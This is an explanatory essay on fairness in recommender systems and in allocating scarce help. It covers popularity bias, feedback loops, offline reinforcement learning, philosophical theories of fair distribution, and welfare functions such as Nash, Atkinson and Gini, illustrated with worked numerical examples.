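Unlike a coach with a limited number of messages to send, a recommender system can show both Alice and Bob a good video. But many systems predict everyone's tastes with one shared model, trained to minimise the average error over all recorded clicks or views. This is a total-benefit objective that gives equal weight to each click or view instead of each person, so someone who watches 200 videos a week has 20 times the weight of someone who watches ten.

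### Items, makers and users

A recommender system can favour some items, makers or users over others. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) write in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* that when a music service favours popular songs too heavily, lesser-known artists lose listeners and income, and listeners get bland recommendations that miss their own tastes.

Much of the research on the "Matthew effect" in recommender systems is about items. *HyCoRec* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the term for systems that keep showing popular items and ignore the rest. Other work is about creators. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) counts an outcome as unfair if a creator ends up with more followers than a better one. In one of its examples, all users have settled on the best and third-best creators, so no later recommendation can help the second-best.

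Treating items more equally can make recommendations worse for users with niche tastes. In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025) tested a method that stops a model from giving popular items higher scores. On Gowalla, a dataset of places where people checked in, the method raised the share of places that appeared in at least one user's top 20 recommendations from 66% to 79%. But for users with niche tastes, the top 20 included 3.8% of the places they had visited, down from 12.0%.

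### How the data loop works

A recommender system shows each user the items it predicts they will like most, and it records responses only to the items it showed. When it retrains on those records, its predictions improve more for often-shown items and frequent visitors than for rarely shown items and infrequent visitors. It then uses these predictions to choose what to show next.

Suppose a system has played song A thousands of times, and 10% of listeners finished it. Song B is new. 12% of all listeners would finish it, but the system has played it to only 25 people. There is about a 41% chance that two or fewer of them finished it, which would make B look worse than A. If the system always plays the song with the higher observed finish rate, it then drops B and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. An overestimate would correct itself, because the system would keep playing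 the song until the extra data brought the estimate down.

Short histories cause a similar problem for users. *MARS* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 35% of users on the Chinese video app Kuaishou have fewer than 1,000 recorded interactions in a month, and that predictions get significantly worse with so little data.

Training on data that doesn't depend on what the system showed can weaken the loop. *Bridging Passive and Active* (2026) describes a live test of a program that suggests conversation starters. The new version also learned from queries people typed themselves. It showed 30.65% more distinct suggestions, but people used the app on only 0.04% more days. Such small effects are normal on large platforms. *AdaF^2M^2* (2025), which reports live tests on the app Douyin Music, calls a rise of about 0.07% in active days "very significant".

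Choosing at random, as Albers and colleagues did with coaches' messages, also breaks the loop.

### When the system learns only from past records

Reinforcement learning can strengthen the loop. Testing new policies on real users is expensive, so companies may train a policy only on records of past recommendations, which researchers call *offline* reinforcement learning. The model that predicts rewards may then be badly wrong about items that rarely appear in the records. Since the policy chooses the items with the highest predicted reward, it tends to pick ones that the model has overrated.

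The usual solution is to make the policy cautious. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, studied a method that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The designer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how cautious the policy is. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.8 for a rarely shown video, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and 0.7 for a popular one, with an uncertainty of 0.1. With λ at 0, the policy picks the rare video. With λ at 0.5, it subtracts half the uncertainty from each reward, leaving 0.55 for the rare video and 0.65 for the popular one, so it picks the popular one. The rare video's uncertainty is high because the system has little data on it, and not showing it keeps the system from collecting more.

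Gao and colleagues measured the share of recommendations that came from the dominant categories, the most popular ones that together covered 80% of items in the training data. As they raised λ, this share rose. The average reward per recommendation also rose, because the policy stuck to videos whose appeal it could predict well. But simulated users quit sooner, which reduced the total reward over a session.

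To counter this, Gao and colleagues added a bonus for reaching situations in which past recommendations had been varied. These are the results on KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 people had watched nearly all of the same 3,327 videos:

| Training method | Reward per recommendation | Recommendations before quitting | Total reward | Share from dominant categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.77 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 36% |
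| Uncertainty penalty | 0.89 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 48% |
| Uncertainty penalty and variety bonus | 0.77 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 38% |

The fall in total reward from 12.0 to 11.4 is well within the variation between results. On a second dataset, the penalty made no difference to the total.

The researchers programmed the simulated users to quit as soon as the system recommended a category it had used in the previous four rounds. Avoiding quick repeats therefore lengthened the sessions, and a policy can do that while still choosing mostly popular categories. This explains why the variety bonus worked so well even though the share from dominant categories was no lower than with no penalty. When the researchers made users remember only the previous round, some other methods did better than theirs.

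Gao and colleagues based the quitting rule on records from a video app and a music service. Among people who were about equally active, those who saw or heard more repetition were generally less likely to return the next day. This is only a correlation, and repetition may not be the cause, since people who are already losing interest may fall back on familiar songs. The records also don't show that anyone leaves after a single repeat.

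The study didn't compare groups of users, but the same penalty could favour some groups if a program used it to allocate help. If coaches had rarely written to people with low confidence, the program's estimate of how much messages help them would be uncertain. The penalty would then steer messages towards the kind of people who had received them before, even if both groups benefited equally.

In later work, Zheng and colleagues extended this research to systems that talk with users, and tried to learn a wider range of each person's tastes from reviews and the words they use. Schirmer and colleagues questioned the assumption that systems should show fewer popular items. They compared the popularity of a modern recommender's suggestions with that of people's past choices. In three of four datasets, the suggestions were on average slightly less popular than the past choices, and in the fourth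 they matched well. Pushing everyone towards less popular items more than doubled the mismatch in two datasets. Adjusting the recommendations separately for each user reduced the mismatch by 4% to 16%, with a loss of ranking accuracy that the researchers capped at 10%.

### A lead that outlasts its cause

In a more recent simulation, *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to create shoppers with personalities, daily schedules and memories. In one run, the recommender gave a pack of Neutrogena make-up wipes slightly more exposure during the first two rounds, then followed the same policy as in a run without the boost. The wipes' lead in total likes kept growing after the boost ended.

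Total likes can't go down, so an early lead would usually last even if the boost had no further effect. The lead's growth is better evidence of a lasting effect, because it means the wipes were still gaining likes faster after the boost ended. Early likes might have improved the product's ranking or stayed in the shoppers' memories, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The result also comes from a single well-known product. When the researchers changed the brand name to the invented "Neutrovia", the wipes received 332 likes after ten rounds instead of 468. The simulated shoppers evidently favoured a brand from the language model's training data, and a brief boost might not have led to a growing lead for an unfamiliar product.

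The simulator's predictions matched the results of 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform more closely than earlier simulators' predictions did. But those experiments compared the average number of pages people visited, which doesn't test whether the simulator correctly predicts how a lead grows.

### Mainstream and niche tastes

*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) compared three equal groups of users, split by how much they liked popular items. The data covered music, films and anime, with 3,000 users for each. Two older algorithms predicted users' ratings, or how much they listened to each artist.

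Predictions were always worst for the group least interested in popular items. The average error for this group was between 3% and 11% larger than for the most mainstream group. The gap was largest for films, where the error was 0.80 stars compared with 0.72 on a five-star scale. For music, however, predictions were most accurate for the middle group, so more mainstream tastes didn't always mean more accurate predictions.

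Liu and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for people with niche tastes. They classed the half of users who chose less popular items as niche, then hid some of each person's past choices from the system and measured how many appeared in its top 20 recommendations. The figures below are for LightGCN, the more accurate of the two models they tested. The mainstream figures are calculated from the published averages, given that each group is half of all users.

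| Dataset | Niche users | Mainstream users | Niche compared with mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 3.2% | 3.8% | 18% lower |
| Yelp businesses | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3% higher |
| Gowalla places | 20.1% | 16.0% | 25% higher |

Gowalla users with niche tastes may be more predictable, for example because they keep to one neighbourhood. An unusual taste is hard to predict only if the system has little other information about it.

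Liu and colleagues also tried giving more weight in training to less popular items and more active users. With the older of their two models, this improved accuracy by an average of 20% across all users and 23% for niche users. With LightGCN, accuracy improved by only about 1% overall, and the gap on Amazon books stayed about the same. A different method, which adjusted the finished rankings in favour of less popular items, reduced accuracy by about 10% on average. Recommendations for niche users can therefore improve without getting worse for everyone else, but none of the methods closed the gap on Amazon books.

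These tests may underestimate how badly a system serves niche users. They count a recommendation as good only if the person chose that item in the past, and people can choose only what they come across. If an earlier system never showed someone an obscure book they would have loved, the test gives a new system no credit for recommending it. KuaiRec largely avoids this problem because its users watched almost everything, but few datasets are like that.

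### Frequent and occasional users

In the data that Liu and colleagues studied, about a quarter of users had niche tastes and were more active than average. These users accounted for between 38% and 45% of all interactions. Adding their data improved recommendations for everyone more than adding data from any other group, so a system that lost them would get worse for mainstream users too.

Many studies of fairness between users wouldn't reveal whether frequent users get better recommendations. As *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (2026) describes, researchers often measure how much the quality of recommendations varies between users. That number would be the same whether frequent or occasional users got the better recommendations.

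The live test by Xiao and colleagues gives more direct evidence that short histories limit how well a system works. For each low-activity user on Kuaishou, their method finds a very active user with similar interests, judged partly from the text and images of the videos each user watches. It then adds the most relevant parts of the active user's history to the low-activity user's own. Time spent in the app rose by 0.728% among low-activity users, a larger increase than for the average user.

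The improvement didn't require worse recommendations for active users. But it doesn't show how large the original gap was, or whether this method closed that gap. Time in the app is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because people may spend longer searching when the recommendations are poor.

Active users can be worse off in other ways. *Alleviating User-Sensitive bias with Fair Generative Sequential Recommendation Model* (2025) found that one of seven categories made up 51.5% of an existing model's recommendations to active users, compared with 37.4% for inactive ones. The article treats this as a sign that active users get stuck in a narrow range of content, but it could equally mean that the recommendations match what they like.

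### When poorly served users leave

If people who get poor recommendations visit less, the system learns even less about them. Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) model this in *Stay or Stray* with a majority group and a niche group who want different things. The system guesses each visitor's group and keeps adjusting to reduce its average error over all visits. People visit more often after a correct guess and less often after a wrong one.

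The niche group starts to drift away when the majority's share of potential users rises above a threshold. In a simplified case where the features that identify each group are equally strong, the threshold is:

threshold = a / (a + s)

Here *a* is how often niche users visit compared with majority users, and *s* is how similar the two groups look to the system, from 0 to 1. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and the majority makes up 60% of potential users. If both groups visit equally often, the threshold is 67%, so the niche group stays. If something halves the niche group's visits, the threshold drops to 50%, which is below the majority's 60%. Niche users then get worse recommendations and visit even less.

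The researchers assumed in their model that wrong guesses drive people away, so its results aren't evidence that they do. They also looked at records of about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Close to half of the listeners who mostly chose niche music left, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly chose popular music.

This difference is much larger than the gaps in accuracy, but poor recommendations may not be the main cause. Niche listeners might leave because the service lacks the music they want, or because they use several services and can more easily drop one. A company could find out by improving recommendations for a random half of its niche listeners and checking whether more of them stayed than in the other half.

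## When is an unequal allocation unfair?

Philosophers disagree about whether a program treats Bob unfairly when it helps Alice instead of him. Those who think it does give different reasons, which lead to different rules for allocating help. Some of these rules conflict, so a policy that is fair under one rule may have to be unfair under another.

### The case that nothing is unfair

On the utilitarian view, Bob has no complaint, because each point of his possible gain counted as much as each point of Alice's. In the three-person example, a message would add 1.0 to Alice's effort score and 0.6 to Bob's, so any rule that sends it to Bob produces 0.4 points less benefit in total, and Alice misses out on the larger gain. Utilitarians usually favour the worse-off because they gain more from help, but Bob would gain less than Alice.

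### Priority for the worse-off

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) starts with an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The family could move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel thought that helping the disabled child was nevertheless more urgent, although other considerations could outweigh this.

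One explanation is that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, which Parfit calls the *Priority View* and philosophers also call prioritarianism. On this view, the coach should write to Bob if each point of benefit to him counts at least 1.67 times as much as a point to Alice, since 1.0 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67. A big enough benefit to Alice would still come first. Parfit doesn't say how large the extra weight should be, and he thinks we can only use our judgement about what is big enough, so a designer has to choose the number.

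The extra weight depends on Bob's own situation, not on how he compares with Alice. In Parfit's analogy, people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Bob's claim to receive help would be equally strong if Alice had never joined the programme.

Fairness also depends on whether "worse off" means worse off now or over a whole life. Someone with a fortunate life might be having a terrible week. A program that has only this week's answers can give priority only to people who are struggling this week.

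### Objecting to the gap

Egalitarians, in Parfit's sense, object to the gap between Alice and Bob. Parfit distinguishes two versions of this view. *Telic* egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, however it came about. *Deontic* egalitarians think we should aim for equality for some other moral reason, typically because unequal treatment is unjust.

Parfit illustrates the difference with a case in which we are about to share out some resources equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. A telic egalitarian has a reason to redistribute them, but a deontic egalitarian may have none, because nobody has treated anyone unfairly.

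In the three-person example, Alice would score 7 and Bob 3 without any messages. A telic egalitarian would want the coach to narrow that gap, while a deontic egalitarian might ask only that the coach share out the messages fairly, even if the gap stays at 4.

The levelling-down objection, which prioritarians avoid, applies only to telic egalitarianism. Suppose a software fault discouraged Alice so much that her score fell to 3, and this helped nobody. Telic egalitarians must accept that the change was better in one way. They can add that it was worse overall, because they care about benefits as well as equality, but many people find it absurd to say that it was better in any way.

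### Equal chances

Parfit notes that when a good can't be divided, as with a coach's message, fairness may require a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance.

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, add that a lottery is quick, hard to corrupt and needs little information about people. It also prevents small differences between people from having drastic effects. In the earlier example, the person ranked 59th got no messages because someone else's index was 0.001 higher. A lottery among people close to the cut-off would give that person a chance of getting messages, with almost no loss of total benefit.

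A lottery among everyone is harder to defend, because it would be as likely to choose a patient who could gain four months of life as one who could gain 40 years.

### Why one principle isn't enough

Persad and colleagues assess eight principles for allocating organs, vaccines and other scarce treatments that save lives.

| Aim | Principle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people equally | Lottery | Include |
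| | First come, first served | Exclude |
| Favour the worst-off | Sickest first | Exclude |
| | Youngest first | Include |
| Maximise total benefit | Save the most lives | Include |
| | Save the most years of life | Include |
| Promote or reward social usefulness | People whose work will save others, such as vaccine makers | Only in some public health emergencies |
| | People who have made sacrifices, such as past organ donors | Only if they are irreplaceable and have suffered serious losses |

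They reject two principles as flawed because both base allocation on irrelevant facts. "First come, first served" favours people with the money, information and free time to reach the front of the queue. "Sickest first" favours whoever is most ill today. It might give a liver to someone who is acutely ill instead of someone with a progressive disease who will be worse off later, even though another liver may not be available by then.

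The other principles are merely insufficient, because each leaves out something relevant. Suppose a hospital can save either one 20-year-old, who would live another 60 years, or three 70-year-olds, who would live another ten years each. Saving the most lives means choosing the three, while saving the most years means choosing the 20-year-old, since the other three would live only 30 more years between them. Neither principle takes into account that the 20-year-old has had far less life. "Youngest first" does, but it would also put a baby with little hope of survival ahead of all four.

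Persad and colleagues therefore recommend a combination of principles that gives the highest priority to people between about 15 and 40. They developed it for life-saving treatment that is always scarce, and think it would be premature to apply it to health care as a whole. The public also seems to favour mixing principles. Cookson and Dolan's *Principles of justice in health care rationing* discusses a study in which small groups considered a rationing decision about four patients. The groups seemed to support a combination of need, total benefit and equality.

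Albers and colleagues added a principle for coaching that isn't among the eight, respect for people's wishes. Their worst-off term is close to "sickest first", but the objection to that principle is weaker here because someone who misses a message this week can get one next week. Their equal-treatment term resembles "first come, first served", but the app measures the time since each person's last message, so nobody can push to the front.

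### Rules that a designer can check

These principles are too vague to test a policy against. Suppose the coach can help *k* out of *N* people in each round, and *pᵢ* is person *i*'s chance of being one of them. Five more exact criteria are:

| Criterion | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Equal probability | pᵢ = k/N for everyone |
| Guaranteed minimum | pᵢ ≥ ℓ for everyone, where ℓ is above 0 and no more than k/N |
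| Proportion to merit | pᵢ / meritᵢ = pⱼ / meritⱼ for any two people |
| Need | If i has a lower baseline than j, j gets help only if i does |
| Equal outcomes | Average outcome in group A = average outcome in group B |

Giving everyone an equal chance of receiving help means that some of it goes to people who don't need it. If Alice, Charlie and Bob are equally likely to get a single message, Charlie gets it a third of the time, and it lowers his score. The expected total is 15.47, compared with 16 if Alice always gets the message.

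Allocating by need can send help to people who can't use it, such as the comatose patient Sheth and colleagues describe. Under the strict version in the table, the health worker would always call that patient before anyone at lower risk.

A program can equalise outcomes between groups by making the better-off group worse off. Averages can also hide differences within a group. If everyone in one group scores 5, while half of the other group score 9 and half score 1, both groups average 5.

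### What a guaranteed minimum costs

Herlihy and colleagues designed a policy called ProbFair that gives every patient at least a minimum chance of help in each round. It first works out how much of the time a patient would spend in the good state in the long run:

share of time = a / (1 − s + a)

Let *a* be the chance of moving from the bad state to the good one, and *s* the chance of staying in the good one. Suppose *a* is 0.2 without help and 0.4 with it, and *s* is 0.7 without help and 0.9 with it. The patient would spend 40% of the time in the good state with no help and 80% with constant help. With a 10% chance of help in each round, *a* averages 0.22 and *s* averages 0.72, so the patient would spend 44% of the time in the good state.

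ProbFair looks for the chances that maximise the total of these shares without going below the minimum. It then runs a weighted lottery that always picks exactly *k* people.

Herlihy and colleagues simulated 100 patients over 180 rounds, with enough help for 20 of them in each round. In the table, 0% is the result when no one gets help, and 100% is the result of the Whittle index, which has no fairness requirement.

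| Policy | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|
| ProbFair with no minimum | 97% |
| ProbFair with a minimum chance of 5.6% | 89% |
| ProbFair with a minimum chance of 10% | 81% |
| Everyone takes turns | 57% |
| Random choice | 50% |

Even without a minimum, ProbFair loses about 3% of the improvement that help brings, because it doesn't take into account which state each patient is in today. The 10% minimum accounts for roughly another 17 percentage points. The percentage loss in total reward is smaller, since patients spend some time in the good state without any help.

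A simpler method did about as well. It reserved some turns for patients who hadn't yet had their guaranteed share, scattered these turns at random through each period, and used the Whittle index for the rest. With equivalent guarantees, it kept 91% and 82% of the benefit and spread help more evenly than ProbFair.

A minimum chance of getting a turn may mean little to people who don't stay long. A patient with a 5.6% chance in each round gets ten turns on average over 180 rounds. But the average stay in the imagined stop-smoking programme is five sessions, and someone with a 5.6% chance in each of those is about 75% likely to get nothing.

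The guarantee also doesn't target people who are doing badly. Herlihy and colleagues define the worst-off as those who would otherwise get no help, and some of them may be doing well without it.

Li and Varakantham guarantee each person help at least η (eta) times in every L rounds, instead of a chance of getting it. The program ranks people by Whittle index as usual, but when someone's guarantee is about to be broken, it chooses that person in place of the lowest-ranked person it had selected.

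In their simulation of 100 people with ten turns a round, they set η at 2 and tried periods of 15, 30 and 50 rounds. With periods of 30 or 50 rounds, the program still did better than choosing at random or by immediate gain, but the 15-round guarantee reduced the benefit significantly. They plotted the loss of benefit but did not give numbers for it.

The 15-round guarantee is impossible if taken literally, because helping 100 people twice takes 200 turns and the program has only 150. The article's condition for a workable guarantee, k × L > N × (η − 1), suggests that each person was promised only one turn per period. That would use two-thirds of all turns with 15-round periods, a third with 30 and a fifth with 50, which would explain why only the shortest period reduced total benefit so much.

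### Favouring people who gain more

Guarantees treat everyone alike, however much they gain from help. *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) later proposed a criterion that takes gains into account. Under this criterion, a policy is fair if it never favours one person over another when helping the other would bring more long-run reward. The paper's algorithm, SoftFair, picks people with a probability proportional to e^(c × gain), where the gain is Q(state, help) − Q(state, no help) and the designer chooses *c*.

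If we treat the effort gains in the three-person example as long-run gains, the formula gives these chances of getting a single message:

| c | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 15.47 |
| 2 | 65% | 29% | 6% | 15.81 |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 15.99 |

This criterion never allows Bob a better chance than Alice, however badly he is doing, so it can entrench her advantage. As *c* rises without limit, SoftFair turns into the policy that maximises total reward and leaves some people with nothing. The criterion permits this, so it doesn't protect those people.

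In a simulation of 100 people with sleep apnoea, SoftFair kept 93% of the benefit. But choosing at random kept 79%, and the margins of error overlapped. The simulated patients were very similar, so it mattered little who got help. SoftFair could lose more of the benefit among people who differ more, as in the simulation by Herlihy and colleagues, where choosing at random kept only 50%.

Criteria of this kind also make learning slower. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes a similar rule from 2017, under which a program may favour one action over another only if the favoured action has a higher long-run reward. If the rewards are unknown at the start, the program can need an exponentially long time to approach the best policy under this rule. SoftFair avoids the problem by assuming that people's responses to help are already known.

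In *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024) wanted a stronger guarantee and a program that could learn as it ran. Under their criterion, each person's chance of help is proportional to their *merit*. Merit depends on how much more of the time the person would spend in the good state with constant help than with none, not on whether they deserve help. For the patient described above, the difference is 40 percentage points.

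In the main experiments, merit was e^(3 × gain). When the program helps one person at a time, this is the SoftFair formula with *c* set to 3, except that it uses a long-run average gain instead of the gain from the person's current state. The criterion therefore also favours Alice over Bob. Because merit is always positive, everyone keeps some chance of help, and even Charlie, whom a message would harm, sometimes gets one.

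Strict proportions can also be impossible when there is more than one message to send. Suppose three people have merits of 8, 1 and 1, and the coach has two messages. The first person should get 80% of the help, which would require a 160% chance of getting a message. Partly for this reason, Sood and colleagues limit their proofs to helping one person at a time.

The researchers measure *fairness regret*, the difference between the chances people should have had and the chances the program gave them, added up over time. They prove that this total grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of learning periods. With 100 times as many periods, the limit on the total rises about tenfold, so the limit on the average error per period falls to about a tenth. This shows that the program learns to follow its own definition of fairness, but the researchers don't report how much total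 reward it loses by doing so.

### Two criteria that cannot both hold

Suppose a programme has 100 confident users who would score 6 without a message and 100 discouraged users who would score 5. A message adds 2 points to anyone's score, and the coach can send 100 messages.

| Criterion | Messages to confident users | Messages to discouraged users | Average score, confident | Average score, discouraged |
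|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability | 50 | 50 | 7 | 6 |
| Equal outcomes | 25 | 75 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The coach can satisfy either criterion but not both. Giving all users an equal chance of a message preserves the original gap, and closing the gap requires giving discouraged users three times the chance that others get. Both allocations add 200 points, so maximising total benefit doesn't favour either one. Equal chances would close the gap only if discouraged users gained 4 points from each message instead of 2.

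A deontic egalitarian could accept the first allocation, since the coach didn't create the gap, while a telic egalitarian would prefer the second. Herlihy and colleagues chose to equalise access to help because a planner controls who gets help but can influence outcomes only indirectly. They also expected that equalising outcomes could greatly reduce total welfare when people differ widely in how readily they keep to treatment. In this example, equalising outcomes doesn't reduce total welfare, but it leaves a confident user having a bad week with only a 25% chance of hearing from the coach.

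## What else can a policy maximise, and what does it cost?

A program with a guaranteed minimum chance of help still maximises the total within that limit. A designer can instead have the program maximise a welfare function that gives more weight to people who are doing badly. In simulations, this has made outcomes much more even but reduced the total reward by anywhere from almost nothing to a third or more. The size of the reduction depends on how much the worst-off gain from help and how much extra weight the designer gives them.

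### The main alternatives

Suppose n people end up with outcomes v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, where higher is better.

| Objective | Score to maximise |
|---|---|
| Total benefit | v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ |
| Maximin | The lowest outcome |
| Nash welfare | v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ |
| Atkinson function | Sum of v^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or of log v if ε is 1 |
| Generalised Gini function | w₁ × lowest + w₂ × second lowest + …, with falling weights |

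Nash welfare is named after the mathematician John Nash, whose solution to a bargaining problem also maximises a product. For a given total, the product is larger when the outcomes are more equal. Two outcomes of 5 multiply to 25, while outcomes of 9 and 1 multiply to 9, although both pairs add up to 10.

The Atkinson function has a setting, ε (epsilon), that controls how much inequality matters. At 0 the function is the total. At 1 it ranks outcomes exactly as Nash welfare does, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As ε grows, the function approaches maximin. A small improvement for someone whose benefit is v counts in proportion to 1/v^ε, so with ε at 1, a little extra for Bob at 3 counts about 2.3 times as much as the same amount for Alice at 7. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses the same family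 of functions, written as a *power mean* with exponent p = 1 − ε.

The generalised Gini function sorts outcomes from worst to best and gives the worst the largest weight. It becomes the average if all weights are equal, and maximin if all the weight is on the worst outcome (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020, *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*).

Atkinson weights depend on how well a person is doing, while Gini weights depend on the person's rank. If someone even worse off than Bob joins the programme, Bob moves from last place to second-last and his Gini weight falls. His Atkinson weight stays the same because his own situation hasn't changed. The Atkinson function is therefore closer to Parfit's Priority View.

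Economists often test such functions against the *Pigou-Dalton principle*, which requires the score to rise when a better-off person loses some amount and a worse-off person gains the same amount, provided it is smaller than the gap between them. Nash welfare satisfies the principle when all outcomes are positive. So do the Atkinson function for any ε above 0 and the generalised Gini function if each weight is smaller than the one before. The total fails because the transfer doesn't change it. Maximin fails when the transfer leaves the lowest outcome unchanged, as in a move from 1, 5 and 9 to 1, 6 and 8.

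Maximin can also give the same score when someone gains and nobody loses. For example, it scores outcomes of 4 and 50 the same as 4 and 5. Mandal and Gan (2023) point out in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* that this violates *Pareto optimality*, which requires the score to rise in such cases. A refinement called *leximin* solves both problems by breaking ties with the second-lowest outcome, then the third, and so on.

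### An example with two groups

Killian and colleagues compare three of these objectives with two units of help to share between two groups. With b units, the first group's outcome is 2b + 1 and the second group's is 4(b + 1). The first group therefore starts at 1 and gains 2 per unit, while the second starts at 4 and gains 4 per unit. Extending their comparison to the Gini and Atkinson functions gives these scores, with the highest in each row in bold:

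| Objective | Both units to the second group: (1, 12) | One each: (3, 8) | Both to the first group: (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | **13** | 11 | 9 |
| Nash welfare | 12 | **24** | 20 |
| Maximin | 1 | 3 | **4** |
| Gini, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | **5.4** | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 4.3 | **4.5** | 4.3 |
| Gini, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | **4.2** |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 (as a power mean) | 1.85 | 4.36 | **4.44** |

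The Gini function can produce any of the three allocations, depending on its weights. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a point for the worse-off group counts as much as 1.5 points for the better-off group. Moving one unit of help from the second group to the first takes away 4 points and adds 2, so it is worthwhile only if a point for the worse-off group counts at least double. The even split has the highest score only when the larger weight is between about 0.67 and 0.75.

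The Pigou-Dalton principle can't determine which weights are right, because it covers only transfers in which nothing is lost. Every function that satisfies it gives the worse-off some priority. How much priority they should get is a moral choice, which the designer makes by setting the weights or ε.

### How the scale affects the answer

The researchers could have recorded the first group's outcomes on a scale ten times as large, or added 10 points to every outcome. Neither change would itself make anyone better or worse off, but either can change who gets help.

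| Outcomes as recorded | Total | Nash | Maximin | Gini (0.7 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First group's outcomes multiplied by 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 points added to every outcome | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

*Units of help that go to the first group.*

Nash welfare multiplies the groups' outcomes together, so making one group's outcomes ten times larger makes every product ten times larger, and the choice stays the same. Fan and colleagues showed this with a simulated agent that gathered gold, gems and swords. When they raised the value of a sword to 50, an agent maximising a weighted sum switched to swords and ignored gems, while the agent maximising Nash welfare kept roughly the same mix.

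Mandal and Gan use this property to argue for Nash welfare. They prove that Nash welfare is essentially the only function that satisfies four axioms: Pareto optimality, continuity, indifference to which person gets which outcome, and dependence only on the ratios between each person's outcomes under different policies. The generalised Gini function does not satisfy the last axiom.

That axiom makes sense if nobody can compare one person's scores with another's. If a point of effort means the same for Alice as for Bob, using the axiom discards useful information. Nash welfare also depends heavily on where zero is. In the stop-smoking experiment, people rated how likely they were to return on a scale from −5 to 5, and multiplying ratings makes little sense when some are negative. A designer would have to add the same number to every rating, and the choice of number could change who gets a message.

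The result also depends on whether the welfare function covers people's overall outcomes or only what they gain from help. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) assigns zero utility to anyone who doesn't get help, so it ignores how well people would do without it. Suppose a message would add 1.0 to Alice's effort and 0.6 to Bob's, and Alice gets the only message with probability p. Their expected gains are p and 0.6 × (1 − p). Nash welfare, the product of these gains, is largest when p is 50%, so Alice and Bob are equally likely to get the message. Maximin makes the gains equal, which gives Bob the message 62.5% of the time.

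Nash welfare always favours Bob when it is applied to overall scores. Including Charlie's score of 5, helping Bob gives a product of 7 × 5 × 3.6 = 126, and helping Alice gives 8 × 5 × 3 = 120. A function that depends only on gains can favour people who gain little, but it can't favour people because they are struggling.

### Why training is harder

A program that maximises the total can add up rewards one round at a time, but the other objectives can't be split up by round. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example with two users, where the first has already received 10, the second has received nothing, and the Gini weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

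| Next action | Score for the next reward alone | Final outcomes | Score for the final outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give (0, 10) | 2 | (10, 10) | **10** |
| Give (5, 5) | **5** | (15, 5) | 7 |

The even split looks better on the next reward alone, but it leaves the users further apart in the end. The right action depends on what each user has already received, so a program that uses only the current state can't reliably choose it. This undermines a standard shortcut in reinforcement learning, *Bellman's principle*, by which the best plan from any state doesn't depend on how the program got there.

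When outcomes depend on chance, averaging them before calculating Nash welfare can hide unfairness. Fan and colleagues compare a policy that gives two users either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal probability, and one that always gives both slightly less than 0.5. Under the first policy, each user gets 0.5 on average, so the Nash welfare of the *average outcomes* is higher. But in every run one user gets nothing, so the *average Nash welfare* is zero. Fan and colleagues maximise average Nash welfare so that a policy that is unfair in every run doesn't count as fair.

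Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue the opposite, that only the welfare of average outcomes can properly guarantee fair treatment. However, their method is based on a theorem about average welfare. The two are equal when outcomes involve no chance, but otherwise average welfare is usually lower.

Pardeshi and colleagues have a more practical reason for using average outcomes. If a coach can write to 58 of 166 people and only gains count, the product of everyone's gains is zero in every round, whoever gets the messages. Over many rounds, luck can even out and the two measures may nearly agree, but this is less likely in a programme where people stay for about five sessions.

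Average Nash welfare is also harder to maximise than the Nash welfare of average outcomes. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best average Nash welfare in every case. They prove this by treating each round as giving one indivisible item to one of several people. Allocating such items to maximise Nash welfare was already known to be hard. This limit doesn't apply to the Nash welfare of average outcomes when the planner knows how people respond.

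### Keeping a separate account for each user
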